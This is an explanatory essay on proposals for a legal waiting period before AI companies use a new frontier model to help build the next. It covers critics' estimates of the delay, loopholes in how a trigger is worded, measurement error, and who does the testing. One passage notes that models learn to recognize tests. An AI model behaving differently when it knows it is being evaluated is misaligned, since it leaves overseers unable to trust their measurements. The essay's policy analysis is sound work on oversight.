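Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer over time.

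This rule also becomes less restrictive automatically as a company trains fewer such models. A 60-day wait applies on about 49% of days if the company trains three a year, on about 8% if it trains one every two years, and never if it trains none.

Critics think the wait is far too short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of how fast AI could accelerate its own development. It finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that reaching the most dangerous levels might take six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would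 then add only 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each wait.

The first estimate depends on a model of very rapid progress, but it suggests the waiting period would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei hoped for. The wait might still be useful for testing each new model. It also has only minor drawbacks, so it could be worth keeping even when danger is unlikely.

The trigger for a wait would need careful wording. If a wait applied only to a model at least five points better than its predecessor on some index, a company could train ten models, each one point better than the last, and never have to wait. Comparing each model with the last one that triggered a wait would prevent this. Rules would also have to allow for measurement error. If a test can underestimate a model's time horizon by half, a rule meant for a true horizon of 40 hours has to take effect at a measured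 horizon of 20 hours. At the recent pace of progress, the rule could then take effect up to about four months early.

Somebody also has to keep testing models during a plateau. Tests saturate and models learn to recognize them, so a government that dismissed its testers in a quiet period might not notice when progress resumed. Companies have reasons to prefer lenient tests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. Larsen and colleagues would have an independent third party do the testing, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one. Amodei's proposed law partly answers Karpf's objection, because it would let government or licensed outside testers block both releases and internal training.

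Measured triggers work best for precautions that people can put in place quickly. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, a trigger meant to start work five years before models can do 1,000-hour tasks would have to be set at 36-second tasks. Slow work, such as training auditors and working out how to control more capable AI, therefore can't wait for a trigger.
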